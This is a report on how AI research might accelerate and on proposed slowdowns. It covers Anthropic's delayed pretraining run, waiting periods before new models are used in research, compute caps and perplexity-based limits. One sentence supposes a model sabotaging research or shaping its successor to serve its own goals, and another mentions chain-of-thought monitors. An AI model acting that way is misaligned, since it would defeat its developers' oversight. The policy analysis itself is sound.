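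Eth and Davidson argue that algorithms that make training more efficient also make experiments more efficient, so the same chips can run more and more of them. In the growth model, effective compute for experiments then rises with S, as labour does, and the feedback loop continues even if compute and labour are complements. This argument is strong for experiments on models of a fixed capability. It is weaker for the most useful experiments, which Forethought thinks need about as much compute as training a leading model. With the same chips, a developer can run more of these full-scale experiments only if it uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs, rather than using them all to train more capable models with the same FLOP. The extra doubling in Davidson's analysis therefore relieves the bottlenecks on both retraining and experiments.

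The more one of these obstacles slows progress, the less the other matters. If scarce experiments hold software progress to twice today's pace, the best run length is still almost five months by Epoch AI's formula, so three-month runs would not slow the developer down. Retraining becomes a serious constraint only if the developer can find new ideas many times faster than today. The full retraining delay therefore matters to someone who expects σ to be near 1, but adds little to the case of someone who expects it to be well below 1.

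Retraining and experiments use the same chips, but in Forethought's model this competition slows software progress only modestly. If a developer gives half of its experiment compute to continuous retraining, progress slows by about 19%. Even if progress depended only on compute and not on labour, it would slow by about a third.

Experts disagree about which obstacle, if any, would stop or slow an intelligence explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes one camp that expects several years of progress in a single year and another that expects harder problems or scarce compute to block the feedback loop. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* treats progress as a function of talent and compute. Nobody has seen how that function behaves when talent is far more abundant than compute, and the post says progress could fizzle out or "go vertical".

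## What deliberate delays to training would change

In autumn 2026, developers and forecasters proposed several ways to slow AI progress. A developer could delay the start of a training run, wait before using each new model in research, or use less computing power for research. Each measure lengthens a different part of the retraining cycle, so estimates of their effects are also evidence of which parts most affect the pace of progress.

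### Anthropic's postponement

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that he still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks developers now need to slow down enough to handle the risks. Anthropic has therefore delayed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no security incident prompted the decision, and the company will extend the delay if its safety work has not progressed enough by January.

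Anthropic is delaying only the large run. It is continuing its smaller research, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time but by no means all, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had already moved dozens, mostly from the teams that work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. Losing those people may slow its research more than starting the run late.

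Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei proposes that legislation set an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

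Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the run's original November date, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did move the run, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

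### How much time each measure would buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate what these steps would do. In the model, a six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The waiting periods have much larger effects on when an AI matches the best human AI researchers, and so fully automates AI research, and on when an AI can automate nearly all white-collar work.

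| Waiting period, kept up throughout takeoff | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Each day of waiting postpones the white-collar milestone by nearly two days, while each day of Anthropic's pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by one to two hours.

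### Why a late start costs little

A developer that starts a run six weeks late keeps finding better algorithms and receiving new chips during the delay. If training efficiency triples every year, it improves by about 13% in six weeks. If the largest cluster grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by about 11% in that time. A run of the usual length then finishes six weeks late but uses about 26% more effective compute. The old trend would have produced the same gain over six weeks, so the new model is back on that trend when it is finished.

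What the developer loses is the help of the new model during those six weeks. If research would go s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, the loss is roughly

lost time = delay × (1 − 1/s)

If a new model makes research 6% faster, a 42-day delay sets research back by about 2.4 days, close to the AI Futures Project's figure. The developer can keep the new model's advantage small by giving its existing model more reinforcement learning during the delay. It can also run experiments on the chips reserved for pretraining until pretraining begins.

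After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI, according to WSOC-TV. As a rough estimate, if AI caused all of the speed-up and it built evenly over the year, a company whose AI tools were six weeks out of date would work about 8% more slowly than with current tools, losing a little over three days in six weeks.

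Later in takeoff, the same delay would set research back much further. If a new model doubled the pace of research, a six-week delay would set research back by about three weeks.

Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company three months ahead of a rival would lose half its lead by delaying six weeks. This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate, because a company can lose customers to a competitor that releases a better model first even if the date when anyone builds a dangerous model hardly changes.

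### Why a waiting period costs more

A waiting period also keeps a new model out of research, but it does so for every generation. Suppose each generation takes 64 days of research at the starting pace, and each new model doubles the pace once researchers can use it. For simplicity, training takes no time.

| Generation | Finished without a waiting period | Finished with a 14-day waiting period | Delay |
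|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day 64 | day 64 | none |
| 2 | day 96 | day 103 | 7 days |
| 3 | day 112 | day 126 | 14 days |
| 4 | day 120 | day 141 | 21 days |
| 5 | day 124 | day 149 | 25 days |

For two weeks after each model is finished, research runs at half the pace it could have reached, which delays the next model by 7 days. The delay is only 4 days for the fifth generation because researchers finish it before the fourth model's waiting period ends, but that still doubles the time the generation takes, from 4 days to 8.

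A waiting period therefore has little effect while AI contributes little to research and a large effect when models improve one another quickly. AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept a rule they expect to have little effect.

The August proposal was stricter than Amodei's. Companies could use a model in AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Models would then usually reach the public before they helped to build their successors, which would give society more time to respond to them. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape the next model to serve its own goals.

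A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post raised two problems with the nine-month rule. First, more capable models would accumulate without developers learning from real use whether those models were safe. Second, it is hard to say when training ends, because developers often continue post-training for months. A regulator would have to decide whether each updated version starts a new waiting period.

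A law's effect would depend considerably on how it settles that question. Lifland assumes that the 60 to 90 days apply to every incremental improvement from January 2027, which he describes as a generous assumption. Amodei's proposal covers only frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. If a rule didn't cover small updates, a developer could make many small improvements to the model it already uses for research, and the real delay would be shorter than the table shows.

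All these estimates come from a single model, which has simulated training runs only since 2026, and the ranges around the medians are wide. The results for waiting periods depend heavily on how much a better AI researcher speeds up research. If a shortage of chips for experiments holds back progress, as people who think labour and compute are poor substitutes expect, s stays close to 1 and even a 90-day waiting period would change little. The estimate for the pretraining delay assumes that developers can improve their existing models in the meantime. They can probably do so for six weeks, but may not be able to for several years.

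### Caps on research compute

Lifland prefers limiting the compute companies use for AI research and development. Unlike a late start, such a limit slows both the training run and the research that would have improved it. In August the AI Futures Project suggested, as an example, that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

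OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and users. If all of the research compute had gone toward making models more capable, the proposal would have cut the compute for that work tenfold. A final run that kept its share of research chips would then take 900 days instead of 90, or use a tenth of the FLOP. Experiments would also shrink, and a survey of researchers by the AI 2027 forecasters suggests that this alone would slow the researchers' work by about 40%.

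*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines a milder restriction, slower growth in compute. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon, because better algorithms come only from experiments that use compute. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable. The assumption also rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so the paper is good evidence for caps only to someone who already doubts such an explosion.

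According to the AI Futures Project, a fixed percentage cap on research adds most of its delay at fairly low levels of capability, while the nine-month waiting period slows progress more at high levels. The group prefers the delay to come late in takeoff, when the risks are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research.

Companies could evade a compute cap in several ways. A customer could generate training data with the company's model and sell it back, so the group would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data. A company could also label capabilities research as safety research. Publishing the results reduces the incentive to do this, because competitors would get the same benefit without paying for the chips. But publishing too much could make the safety research less useful, since companies would avoid using their production code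 in it.

The legal route is uncertain too. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post argued that no federal statute explicitly covers compute allocation or frontier training runs, and that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

A cap on single training runs would not be enough, because a company could still use as much compute as it liked on experiments and many smaller runs. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute and a progressive tax below it, with a limit on individual runs only as a safeguard against evasion. The essay also warns that pausing and resuming before the critical period may not add time during that period and could even reduce it. Anthropic's delay illustrates one way this could happen on a small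 scale. If companies keep buying chips during a pause, they can train larger models as soon as it ends. The essay therefore favours caps that rise over time and taxes whose rates a government can adjust.

Any American limit also reduces the lead over China, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates at 6 to 7 months. A 60 to 90 day waiting period that postponed automation by 3.5 to 5 months could use up half or more of that lead. But the article also estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods, so slower American progress would slow them too. It concludes that restricting compute or automated research would eliminate a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies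 stopped altogether.

### Limits based on perplexity

Amodei's essay also calls for laws that block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Pachocki had made a more specific proposal eight days earlier in a post for OpenAI. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out for signs of misbehaviour.

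After OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing mathematics problems in quick succession, Pachocki concluded that AI could produce a similar burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He expects AI to also speed up alignment and monitoring research, but not enough to keep pace with those advances.

If algorithms became ten times as efficient, a developer could train a much more capable model under the same FLOP cap. A limit based on perplexity would account for this improvement, because the more capable model would have lower perplexity. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, writing in a personal capacity, considers perplexity a much better guide than compute alone, though not clearly the right measure.

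Perplexity scores are hard to compare across developers, who split text into tokens differently, train on different mixtures of data and test on different text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection and that Google DeepMind researchers noted that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Pachocki acknowledges that the choice of test text matters. For example, scores on OpenAI's code understate the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models trained on. Under a binding limit, a developer might exploit this by leaving some of the relevant material out of pretraining and teaching it later.

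The limit would also not restrict post-training. A developer that reached it could not pretrain a better base model, but could keep improving its existing one with reinforcement learning, tools and faster inference. Those methods probably produced most of OpenAI's progress before 2026, so a perplexity limit could take a year or more to slow progress much, unless the other measurements Pachocki wants to include reflected these gains. He has not proposed a value or date for the first limit.
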